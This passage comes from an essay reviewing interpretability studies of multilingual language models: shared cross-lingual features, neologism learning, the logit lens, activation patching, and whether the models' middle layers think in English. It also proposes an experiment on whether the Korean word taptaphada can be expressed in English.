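Researchers can tell these possibilities apart, at least in principle. If the feature is a mixture, the texts that activate it should fall into groups that each have a reasonable label. If it is an artefact, it will often disappear when researchers retrain the tool on different text. If it stands for a new concept, bilingual readers who study the texts that activate it should be able to predict which new texts will activate it, even if they cannot say how they know.

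It is also a mistake to trust a feature's label because it sounds right. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) selected features that were active for both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described the content. If the labels were accurate, the same features should have been active for a Serbian translation. Nothing in the labels indicated that language or alphabet mattered, but the features failed to activate for the Serbian versions up to four times as often as for an English rewording. They also failed for Serbian in Cyrillic letters up to 1.35 times as often as for the same words in Latin letters. Karne notes that the selection method inflates the gap between languages, but not the gap between alphabets.

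A feature labelled "frustration" might therefore work well in English but inconsistently in Korean. Or it might track *taptaphada* closely and be labelled "frustration" because a model looked at the Korean examples and chose the nearest English word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give a similar warning about a well-known "sentiment neuron" in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. The neuron's activity matches human judgements of positive and negative text reasonably well, but its familiar name encourages people to assume the match is complete.

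### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people need new words for what models have learned. They compare the situation to Korean *jeong* and Dutch *gezelligheid* (a warm cosiness in company), which take a lot of English to explain. But they accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, even if the description is long and cumbersome. They want new words so that people don't have to repeat that description every time, which is again the modest view and not premise 4.

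They also point to AlphaZero, a chess program in which a team that included Kim found strategies that were new to human experts. Four grandmasters, all winners of world titles, learned some of these strategies by studying chess positions. This shows that people could acquire the concepts, but it leaves open how well English sentences could have conveyed them.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal experimentally in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added one word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only that word's input vector, keeping all the model's original weights frozen. The vector began as a copy of the one for an unrelated word, such as "accurate". Each of the 2,100 training examples had a prompt containing a question and a request that used the new word to describe the kind of answer wanted. The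 reply had a particular property, such as being one sentence long, flattering or deliberately wrong.

The training examples never explained the new word, but the model could often describe its meaning when asked. For the "wrong answer" word, it wrote that the answers showed a complete lack of understanding of the prompt. A larger model condensed the replies to twelve such questions into one English description. Hewitt and colleagues then replaced the new word in the prompt with this description and measured how much of the behaviour it produced, a test they call plug-in evaluation. On their scale, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

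Over seven properties, the new word scored 92% on average and a one-paragraph English description scored 83%. The best single-word synonym that the model suggested scored 39%. For this model, the results are roughly what one would expect for a lexical gap, where English can largely describe a concept but has no single word for it.

In one case that the average hides, a word for replies that use "like" very often scored 103%, while its English description scored only 32%. English can easily describe the property by saying that about one word in eleven is "like", but the model, or the larger one that summarised its replies, did not find that description. If the same thing happened with *taptaphada*, nobody would have an obvious better description, and people could easily mistake the failure for proof that no English description exists.

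The successes are also limited evidence for concepts that English cannot express, because the researchers defined all seven properties in English before they trained the words. In a more demanding case, the new word meant replies to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to its standard reply. Requests with the new word produced such replies 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples. English can state this property in a sentence, but a person who read that sentence would still not know how to write such a reply.

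Plug-in evaluation also measures how a description affects a model, not how well a person understands it. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that stood for one-sentence answers. No English speaker would understand a request for "a lack answer", but the request cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also made Gemini's much shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A high score therefore counts against premise 4 only if people can also understand the description. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that it is still unknown under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

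Text cannot always reproduce the effect of a learned word. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained a model further with such a word in the prompt. In most of their tests, none of about a thousand typed prompts, including the model's own synonyms for the word, came close to putting the model in the same internal state as the word did. A model can therefore have states that no ordinary description is known to produce, but if a state can't be described in any language, Korean is no better than English for that purpose.

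## Evidence that concepts are shared across languages

Researchers have tested several models with several methods and have generally found that the same question in English and Chinese activates many of the same features in the middle layers. If the models kept separate stores of concepts for the two languages, those features should be different.

### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, completes the same sentence in three languages. The model completes the English prompt, *The opposite of "small" is "*, with "big". It completes the French version, which uses *petit*, with *grand*, and the Chinese version, which uses 小, with 大.

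The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and used it to draw an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph shows the active features and how strongly each one influences the others and the answer. A complete graph is too big to read, so they pruned the features and connections that contribute little to the answer and grouped the remaining features by meaning.

The three graphs show much the same steps. On the word for "small", features for small size become active. At the end of the prompt, features for antonyms become active, and the two groups together activate features for large size. Other features indicate the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. The large-size features and the language features then together produce the word for "big" in the right language.

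The groups that Lindsey and colleagues describe as multilingual contain 27 features. Twenty of them (about three quarters) were active in all three prompts, one in each language, but only ten (37%) appeared in all three pruned graphs. Pruning removes active features that contribute too little to the answer, so only these ten clearly mattered in every language. That number depends partly on the pruning cut-off, since a feature that falls just below it in one language is not counted.

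Because a transcoder only approximates the model, the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. They split the task into three parts (the operation, the word it applies to, and the language) and changed one at a time.

Suppressing the antonym features and activating synonym features from the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "* changed the operation, so the model gave a synonym of "small" in English, French or Chinese, depending on the prompt. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat, also from an English prompt, changed the word, so the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. Replacing the early features that represent the language made the model give the opposite of "small" in the new language.

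These results are stronger evidence than the counts, because features taken from English prompts had the right effect in the middle of a Chinese computation. However, the operation swap required unusually strong activation. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their level in the English synonym prompt, and the answer changed only once they reached about four times that level. A model may never enter such a state by itself, so the experiment shows that the Chinese computation *can* use these features but is weaker evidence that it normally does. The threshold was about the same in all three languages, which supports the view that the features are shared, because features that belonged to English would probably need stronger activation in French and Chinese.

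The graphs also miss part of the mechanism, because the antonym features seem to work largely by changing which earlier words the model attends to, and the transcoder does not capture this. Lindsey and colleagues add that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. They also found signs that English is the default output, so concepts can be shared across languages even if the model favors English.

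### Measuring the overlap

A single sentence about size could be a special case. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that became active anywhere in each version. They compared the versions by intersection over union:

overlap = features active in both texts ÷ features active in at least one of them

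Suppose 200 features are active for the English paragraph, 180 for the French one, and 120 for both. Then 200 + 180 − 120 = 260 features are active for at least one, and the overlap is 120/260, or about 0.46. The overlap would be 1 if the two paragraphs activated exactly the same features and 0 if they shared none.

Any two texts share some features, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages. Compared with that baseline, translations overlapped little in the first and last layers and much more in the middle ones. This is consistent with the model converting words into a common form, processing that form, and converting the result back into words.

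Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was largest for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs. Some of the overlap between English and French could come from spelling, because they share an alphabet and thousands of similar words. Chinese is written in different characters, so spelling cannot explain its overlap with either language.

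Two texts that mean the same thing can't realistically be expected to reach an overlap of 1, so 0.46 is not as low as it may sound. The feature-label study by Karne compared 300 English sentences, from news, children's and travel writing, with Russian translations of reworded versions. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, overlap averaged 0.39 across layers, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences, and peaked at 0.57 a little before the middle of the network. An English sentence and an English rewording of it reached only 0.63, so a good part of the missing overlap comes from the change of wording rather than the change of language.

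Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, separated meaning from spelling more cleanly. A Serbian sentence in Latin letters has no tokens in common with the same sentence in Cyrillic. The feature overlap between the two versions rose from 0.50 in the smallest of five Gemma models (270 million parameters) to 0.65 in the largest (27 billion). For unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts, it fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. By this measure, the two versions of a sentence were only slightly more alike than unrelated sentences in the smallest model, but much more alike in the largest. The study used only 30 sentences and no interventions, and it covered one language in two alphabets. Still, the results make it unlikely that features in large models are mostly tied to particular strings of letters.

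The features active in different languages overlap more for longer texts than for short ones. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, considered whether this is noise, since a longer text gives more features a chance to activate for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Alternatively, the model may need some context to work out what a text is about, and its representations in different languages may converge as it does so.

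To test whether noise explained the trend, Jermyn and Gurnee compared single sentences, which are on average as long at the end of a paragraph as at the start. If noise were the cause, the first and last sentences of an English paragraph and its French translation should overlap equally, but the last sentences overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. So context made translations more alike and unrelated texts less alike, which is hard to explain by noise. They ask readers to treat the result as something a colleague might mention at a lab meeting. If it holds up, a fair test of *taptaphada* needs several sentences of an English story, not an isolated phrase.

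The result that casts the most doubt on shared concepts comes from *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026), which treats clusters of nearby token vectors, rather than directions, as concepts. The researchers took 5,000 English sentences with Mandarin translations and calculated how much of the two sentences' activity fell into the same clusters, on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they shuffled the pairs.

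| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

GPT-2 shows no effect, which is unsurprising because its training text is almost all English. The other models show a small effect, which gets slightly smaller as model size increases within the Qwen family. The effect was largest in fairly early layers, where it reached about 0.1. Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing between distant languages depends on how a model was trained and does not arise in every model.

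Their clusters are coarse, though. A cluster needed at least 50 of the 100,000 tokens sampled, and typically more than half the tokens ended up in no cluster. Many clusters are grammatical, and unrelated sentences can easily share those, which raises the control figure and leaves less room for a difference. I would not take the small numbers as evidence that English and Mandarin concepts are mostly separate. But they show that how much is shared depends heavily on what a researcher counts as a concept.

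### Layers and training mixtures

Comparing finished models cannot show which part of their training produced the shared features. Harrasse and colleagues could test this on the models they had trained with different proportions of English. Four of these models learned from web text and had 12 layers and 177.6 million parameters each. Another four learned from translated children's stories and were smaller, with 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters each. They also examined Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta.

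Each layer's entropy score is the average over its features, with more weight given to features that are active more often. In the 12-layer models, this score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the end. The pattern held for every training mixture, including one without English, and also appeared in Llama. So even a model trained on 90% English and 2.5% Arabic used features in its middle layers that were active in many languages.

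The 4-layer models showed no such rise. Harrasse and colleagues suspect that a model needs a minimum size before the pattern appears. That may be right, but the small models were also trained on different data, simple stories, which could explain the result instead. Harrasse and colleagues also call the shared middle layers a property of the architecture, but their evidence doesn't show this, because all their models have the same basic design.

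In the attribution graphs, the path to the next word ran through multilingual clusters in the middle layers when that word had a meaning of its own. An example is "seasons", which completes "winter, spring, summer and autumn are the four". For determiners, such as "the", the path stayed mostly within one language. A model can therefore share its representation of seasons across languages without sharing how each language uses articles.

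When the researchers trained the models further on Arabic, Chinese or German, features changed most in the last layers, where the model turns a representation into words of a particular language. So a model that answers badly in Arabic may have the concept but be poor at putting it into Arabic words. Likewise, a model that describes *taptaphada* well in Korean and clumsily in English may just be better at putting the concept into Korean words.

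### Grammar

Grammar is a harder test than "small", because languages divide it up differently. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, compared the mainly English Llama-3-8B with Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical category, such as number, tense or gender, they trained a probe on vectors from the middle layer. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features with the most influence on each probe, and compared the lists across languages.

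The lists overlapped by up to 50% for some categories. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. The two models gave similar results, so sharing concepts across languages does not seem to require a balanced mixture of languages.

To test how much the shared features mattered, the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages. The average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered accuracy almost as much, to 64%. The probes therefore rely mostly on a small number of features that many languages share.

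Probes cannot show that a model uses this information, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed one feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a present tense into a past one, or a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical categories. For some categories, a single feature was too weak. They also had to set features well outside their normal range, and the output sometimes became nonsense, so this test has the same weakness as the operation swap in Claude.

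Gender is the most interesting case here because English marks it on little more than *he*, *she* and related pronouns, yet a model trained mostly on English has a feature for it that works across 15 languages. This supports the third hypothesis, that models have a shared store of concepts that is wider than English, but only modestly, because English has some gender marking and a grammatical category is not much like an emotion. Brinkmann and colleagues also think that the shared categories are probably biased towards the way English handles them. Languages can also apply a shared category differently, so German and French text may both activate a feature for feminine nouns even though the two languages differ on which nouns are feminine.

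### Averaging a concept over several languages

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can separate a word's meaning from its language, which overlap between representations does not show. It used activation patching in Llama 2 7B. Each prompt gave five examples of word translation, such as "ant" followed by its French equivalent, and then a new word to translate.

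In an exploratory experiment they used two prompts. One asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the vector at the end of the first prompt into the same position in the second, at one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

- In layers 0 to 11, the copy made no difference and the model answered "lemon" in Chinese.
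- In layers 12 to 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian.
- In later layers, it answered "book" in Italian.

At that position, then, the model determines the output language first and the concept a few layers later, so the two can vary separately to some extent.

Dumas and colleagues saw two explanations for this. The model might represent the concept and the language independently. Or the two might be entangled, so that it has one representation for "book" in German and a different one for "book" in French, and knows how to get from each to every output language. If they are independent, the vector for a word is roughly a sum:

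vector = concept part + language part

The average over several languages is then:

average = concept part + average of the language parts

If a model represents a concept separately from the language expressing it, the concept part is the same in every language, so averaging across languages leaves it intact. If the two are entangled, there is no common part to preserve, and the model should translate worse when given the average.

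Researchers collected a model's vectors for "book" from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian input words, averaged them, and inserted the average where the French word for "lemon" had been. The model translated the inserted concept into Chinese more reliably than when the vector came from a single language. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. The researchers compare it to a majority vote, in which the errors of individual languages cancel out. Mixing languages also helped six other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya.

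This is strong evidence against complete entanglement, but it has two limits. First, one of the five input languages was Chinese, which was also the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word that the model was supposed to produce. Second, if the Korean vector for a word contained the shared concept plus a shade of meaning found in no other language, averaging over five languages would shrink that shade to a fifth of its size. The test would not detect the loss, because the model only has to name the right thing. A shared concept with a small language-specific addition would therefore also have passed the test, which Dumas and colleagues used to compare independence with entanglement.

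They also had the model define the averaged concepts. For the English definitions, they averaged vectors from words in languages such as Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean, but not English. The resulting definitions were at least as close to those in a reference dictionary as the ones the model wrote when given the English word. A model can therefore describe in English a concept taken entirely from words in other languages. The concepts here were things like clouds and ants, but the same result for *taptaphada* would be strong evidence against premise 4.

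### How shared concepts develop in training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment with 398 nouns on 26 training snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages. They also removed the problem with Chinese by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt from the average. In one example, the prompt asks for the French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt". The researchers insert an average for "mill" from other language pairs, and the test succeeds if the model writes *moulin*.

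Almost from the first snapshots, and for most pairs of languages, the model translated inserted concepts about as accurately as it translated the same words normally, or more accurately. To test whether it learned English concepts first and connected the other languages later, the researchers also inserted vectors from a task in which the model only copies an English word. These vectors worked best early on when the answer had to be in English, though not by much. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, they had no advantage over the average from other languages. An English-first stage could still have ended before the first snapshot, by which time the model had trained on roughly 48 billion tokens.

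Concepts were shared less where training data was scarce. Patching helped most with answers in English, less with Chinese and least with Russian. Rare nouns failed more often than common ones, and a few failed almost every time. OLMo-2, trained on a nominally English corpus, also showed shared concepts, but its English vectors clearly outperformed the others, especially at the start.

The researchers then read the translations and found that some of the apparent gains were changes in behaviour. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model wrote "avocado" without the patch and "attorney", the listed answer, with it. The average had made the model pick the other sense without teaching it anything about the word. Similarly, the model copied French *tour* unchanged into English without the patch but wrote "tower" with it. These cases undermine the idea that averaging yields a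 *better* concept, but not the conclusion that the concept is shared, since the meaning still came from other languages.

The Spanish word *mañana* is more relevant to untranslatable words. It means both "morning" and "tomorrow", which most of the other languages express with separate words. The model normally translated it as "morning", but translated it as "tomorrow" when patched with the average across languages, which kept only one of the two meanings. So the method tends to erase what is peculiar to one language, which is what someone looking for a Korean-only concept would want to keep.

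Many of the wrong answers were close. Native speakers who labelled them found that the model chose a word that was too general, such as "drink" for "liquor", more often than one that was too specific. Körner and colleagues expected this, because a concept poorly aligned with the shared space tends to end up at a broader term. If a model translated *taptaphada* as "frustration", it might be for the same reason, and we could not tell from the answer whether the model lacked the missing detail or lost it in translating the word into English.

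### Words that researchers chose because they translate

None of these experiments could have found an untranslatable concept, because their designs exclude such concepts. Dumas and colleagues took the concepts for the definitions from a list of 200 "picturable" words in Basic English, a simplified form of English. Körner and colleagues needed nouns with translations in 11 languages. Brinkmann and colleagues kept only grammatical categories that their data marks in at least six languages, which would have ruled out a distinction made by only two or three. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not study words like German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature that comes from being alone in the woods, and say it would be interesting to know how models represent them.

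The Claude study seems to have used paragraphs written in English, which Claude then translated into French and Chinese. A text originally written in English cannot contain anything that English is unable to express. A fairer test would start with letters, novels or family arguments in Korean and measure which features disappear in English translation.

Overlap scores also do not rule out differences in content between languages. In the worked example, 140 of the 260 features were active in only one of the two languages. Many of those may be language markers, spelling features or tool errors, but others could represent content that only one version conveys, and the score does not distinguish between them. It would also not reveal a single extra concept, because one more feature active only in the French text would lower the overlap from 120/260 (0.462) to 120/261 (0.460).

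The best reply is that the sharing appears in whole paragraphs on many topics, not just in hand-picked words, and a paragraph of reasonable length is likely to contain some expressions without an exact equivalent. The sharing also appears in grammar, in models from several developers, and in models trained on very different mixtures of languages. If the middle layers generally stored concepts separately for each language, at least the Claude paragraphs and the averaging experiments should have given different results. It would be odd for training to produce one shared store for nearly all concepts and a separate Korean one for *jeong*.

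I find that a convincing reason to expect *jeong* in the shared store, but it is an extrapolation, and it is least secure for this kind of word. A model probably learns to share "mill" because people write about mills in similar ways in many languages, and because its training text includes translations of the word. A word without an equivalent has fewer translations, and people write about it less similarly across languages. Results from EuroLLM support this. Rare nouns aligned worst, and exact translations became more common late in training, when the developers added texts with translations into several languages at once. A model could therefore represent a frequent Korean word very well but have seen little English text that would put it in the same state.

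## Whether the shared representation is English

A model can share concepts across languages even if those concepts mainly fit English. If it converted every Korean sentence into an English-like representation before processing it, the middle layers might reduce *taptaphada* to plain frustration. The later layers would then have little information for recovering the full meaning, though the model could still answer in fluent Korean using the English concept.

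Robert West, a computer scientist at EPFL, gave a similar warning in the ETH Board's 2024 *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, saying that "what you cannot express in English will not be expressed". West was referring to developers who translate a user's text into English before giving it to the model, then translate the output back. The model never receives details left out of the first translation. Inside the model, however, meaning doesn't have to be put into English words. The middle layers pass on vectors of several thousand numbers, and a vector close to that of an English word can carry a lot of other information.

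### "Flower" in the middle layers of Llama 2

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then asked for the Chinese for *fleur* ("flower"). The last layer gave the right answer, 花. The middle layers gave the highest score to "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

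The researchers repeated this with 139 Chinese words and with smaller sets of German, French and Russian ones. The model had to translate a word, repeat it, or fill it into a blank. When the largest model translated into Chinese, its 80 layers fell into three phases:

- In layers 1 to 40, the lens spread the probability almost evenly over the vocabulary.
- In layers 41 to 70, the English word was the most likely.
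- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

The model may translate the input into English, work in English and translate the result back, or its middle layers may hold concepts that belong to no language but lie closest to English words. Wendler and colleagues prefer the second interpretation. They measured how closely each internal vector lines up with the vectors of output tokens, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The middle layers scored about 20%, and the figure rose to 30% only when Chinese replaced English. Most of what a middle-layer vector contains therefore has little to do with the next word.

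A toy example, adapted from a sketch in their paper, shows how English words can come out on top without any translation. Suppose a vector has three numbers: one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), one for sweetness and one for everything else. The model's current vector is (0, 10, 30). The English token "sweet" has the vector (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and the Chinese token 甜 has (0.8, 0.6, 0). The lens multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results:

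- "sweet": 0 × (−0.6) + 10 × 0.8 + 30 × 0 = 8
- 甜: 0 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 + 30 × 0 = 6

After the softmax, "sweet" is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as 甜. But the model's vector has a zero for language, so it is no more English than Chinese. "Sweet" scores higher because training has aligned the English word more closely with the concept. The 30 affects neither score, so the lens would give the same result whatever that number represented.

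Some researchers still favour the first reading. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, describe Llama-3.1-8B as translating Korean into English in its early layers. They point out that its vectors for Korean inputs soon become very similar to those for English inputs. But the vectors would be just as similar if Korean and English inputs both converged on a common form. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) also found correct answers in several languages in the middle layers of a Llama 3.1 model. The mix of languages was similar whatever the target language was, which is hard to explain if the model translates everything into English.

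### Models trained on Japanese

If the middle layers favour English because of the training text, training on different text should change the result. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 with two models of the same size. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, while LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The researchers tested 166 phrases. Because Japanese words often take several tokens, they multiplied the probabilities of successive tokens instead of using only the first token's probability.

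When the answer had to be in Japanese, Llama 2 used English as an intermediate language, while Swallow showed both English and Japanese in its middle layers. LLM-jp showed almost no English when it repeated a Japanese word or filled in a blank. Its middle layers favored English when the answer was in French and Japanese when the answer was in Chinese. So the intermediate language depends on the training mixture and sometimes on the task.

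Later work supports this. *OpenSeal* (2026) still found an English phase in two newer models when they had to fill in Chinese words, but this phase was generally weaker in the model trained on a more multilingual mixture. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 shifts to English in earlier layers than Swallow or a model trained to reason in Japanese, though the paper treats the lens as only suggestive evidence.

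Zhong and colleagues also give an example that looks like flattening. They asked in Japanese which month the Japanese school year starts. The answer is April, but in the middle layers of Llama 2 the lens showed "September" and "nine", which would be right for an American school. April appeared only in the later layers. LLM-jp did not go through the American answer first. This is one question from a small set, and Llama 2 did answer it correctly, so the information about Japan must have reached the output somehow.

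Another experiment used 30 pairs of English and Japanese synonyms to calculate the average difference between Swallow's vectors in layer 26, where the English word usually had the highest score, and in layer 40, the last one. Adding this average to a layer-26 vector changed the top words to Japanese. The change was concentrated in a few of the vector's 5,120 numbers, so switching the language seems to leave most of the vector unchanged. But a fixed shift adds the same numbers to every word's vector. If the middle layers had already reduced *taptaphada* to frustration, a similar shift to Korean would produce a Korean word for frustration and could not restore the rest of the meaning.

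### Whole sentences and English steering vectors

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the strongest case for English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the lens showed the English equivalent of each word before the model wrote it. For instance, when Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed English words for *eau* ("water"), *lac* ("lake") and *soleil* ("sun"), but not for *du* or *le*.

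The Mandarin results are the easiest to interpret because Mandarin and English share no spellings. Dutch and English share some, such as "water", so when the lens shows that word, it could be from either language.

| Model | Languages its developers trained it for | Mandarin words that appeared first in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
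| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Nouns and verbs went through English most often, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama and Aya. This fits Harrasse and colleagues' finding that the path to a determiner stays mostly within one language. But a word like *taptaphada*, which English lacks, is a content word and so belongs with the nouns and verbs that most often went through English.

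Schut and colleagues then made steering vectors for 72 target words, such as "animal", from sentences in each language, and added them while a model was writing. They also added a vector for the output language. A trial succeeded if the model's sentence contained the target word and still made sense. In general, vectors made from English sentences worked best, even better than those made from sentences in the output language. The researchers argue that if the representation were universal, every language's vectors should work about equally well.

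That argument shows an advantage for English, but not that the concepts themselves are English. An English vector can steer a French sentence only if the two languages share something. A model trained mostly on English also probably represents English sentences with less noise, so vectors computed from them may just isolate the topic better. This is consistent with the averaging experiments by Dumas and colleagues, in which combining several languages gave a better vector than using one.

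Schut and colleagues also mixed the vectors for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch. The models generally still gave correct capitals, but the language of the answer changed, tending towards English. The researchers suggest that a model may hold more than one representation of a concept, or hold one that it does not use when it writes. Either possibility would help explain why studies of single words find more sharing between languages than studies of whole sentences.

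### A model without English, and English as the default

Harrasse and colleagues trained one model without English, on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its features were most multilingual in layers 5 and 6, in the middle of the network, as in the models that had learned English. The multilingual features in this model cannot depend on English, because it never learned English.

In the models that did learn English, features for the other languages overlapped with English features by 77% to 84%, and with one another by 89%. If English were the hub that connected the other languages, one would expect the overlap with English to be the highest. However, the overlap with English rose with its share of the training text. A model can therefore form shared concepts without English, but a model trained on 90% English may still fit them to English. These were small models, and the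 overlap doesn't show whether the shared features can represent *taptaphada*.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small". The features for size were multilingual, but they had stronger direct connections to English output words than to French or Chinese ones, which depended more on additional features that indicate the language. The model would therefore tend to produce English by default.

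A default of this kind could account for much of what the logit lens shows. The lens skips the remaining layers, which provide much of the shift towards Chinese, so its output favours the English word. On this account, "flower" in a middle layer is the word the model would produce if it stopped there, which does not imply that the model represents flowers in English.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching to separate the default from the meaning. They looked for passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the vector at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the vector from a successful prompt about a different passage.

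In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the effects appeared in this order when the successful prompt asked for English:

- At layer 16, the copied vector switched many outputs to English. A vector from the wrong passage worked just as well, so at this point it supplied the language and no detectable content.
- At layer 17, the right passage began to matter. In a separate multiple-choice reading test, a vector from the same question in another language raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71%, while one from a different question left it near chance.

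Switches to a language other than English mostly came at layers 22 to 24, and often failed. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, though less sharply in Llama. Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default, which goes slightly beyond the experiment because the copied vectors came from prompts that asked for English. Still, the results show that a signal for English can take effect before the content does and separately from it. A middle-layer vector may therefore favour English words for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

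### What a vocabulary cannot show

The amount of English that researchers find also depends on their tool. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same vectors. Two were the logit lens and the tuned lens, which first adjusts each vector to resemble the final layer's vector. The third did not use the vocabulary, but described each language as a cloud of points at each layer and calculated which cloud a new vector most likely belonged to.

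On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens detected the most English, while the other two methods gave more weight to the language of the question. In Llama-3.1, the logit lens still showed strong English in layers where the clouds already indicated the question's language. Bayazit and colleagues do not say which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's "internal language" to check. Each method also has its own bias. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it can miss English in the intermediate layers. The clouds come from text in each language, so they may reflect its script or grammar.

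The logit lens's main limitation for studying lexical gaps is that it can return only single tokens, however poor the match. It also misses directions that do not line up with the vocabulary, as *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) notes. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information a model relies on later may never appear as a top token. Newer versions of the lens look for directions that make a word more likely later in the text, but any that keep one direction per token can still return only single tokens.

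If the lens shows "frustrated" for *taptaphada*, the model may have reduced the word to frustration, or "frustrated" may just be the token nearest to a more precise concept. The studies of Llama 2 could not have distinguished these possibilities. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that are one token long and have a one-token English translation, so the nearest English word was also the right one.

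A vector's closeness to an English word is weak evidence of whether English can express its meaning. The German word *übermorgen* means "the day after tomorrow". If a lens showed "tomorrow" for it, that word would be wrong by a day, yet English expresses the meaning exactly in four words. A vector might also lie very close to "bread" and still contain some detail that no English description conveys. And if the lens showed a Korean fragment for *taptaphada*, that would not mean English couldn't express the concept.

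### A test that would separate the two

Researchers could compare the Korean word with both the nearest English word and a full English description. They would start with short scenes that Korean speakers have sorted into those where *taptaphada* fits and those where a person is frustrated in some other way. The model would then see a meaningless placeholder and have to say which scenes it fits. In separate runs, the researchers would replace the placeholder's vector with one from:

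1. a Korean passage that uses *taptaphada*;
2. an English passage that uses "frustrated", or whichever word the lens ranks first;
3. the end of an English description that does not mention the Korean word.

Korean words that have an English equivalent would again serve as the control. If the three vectors do not work about equally well for those words, the transplant method is flawed.

Two recent tools could help to find good descriptions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) compares a model's vector with candidates that are several tokens long. Its method ranked the right concept in the top ten in 36.6% or 54.5% of cases, depending on the version, against 21.7% for an alternative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector in ordinary language,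 then rebuilds the vector from that text. If an English text let researchers rebuild the vector for *taptaphada* as accurately as those for ordinary words, the text could be missing little of the meaning.

If the Korean vector sorts the scenes no better than the one for "frustrated", the model has probably reduced the Korean word to "frustrated". If the Korean vector and the description both sort the scenes well and "frustrated" does not, the model has a distinct concept that English can express, even though the lens shows the wrong word. The "shared and wider than English" hypothesis predicts this second result.

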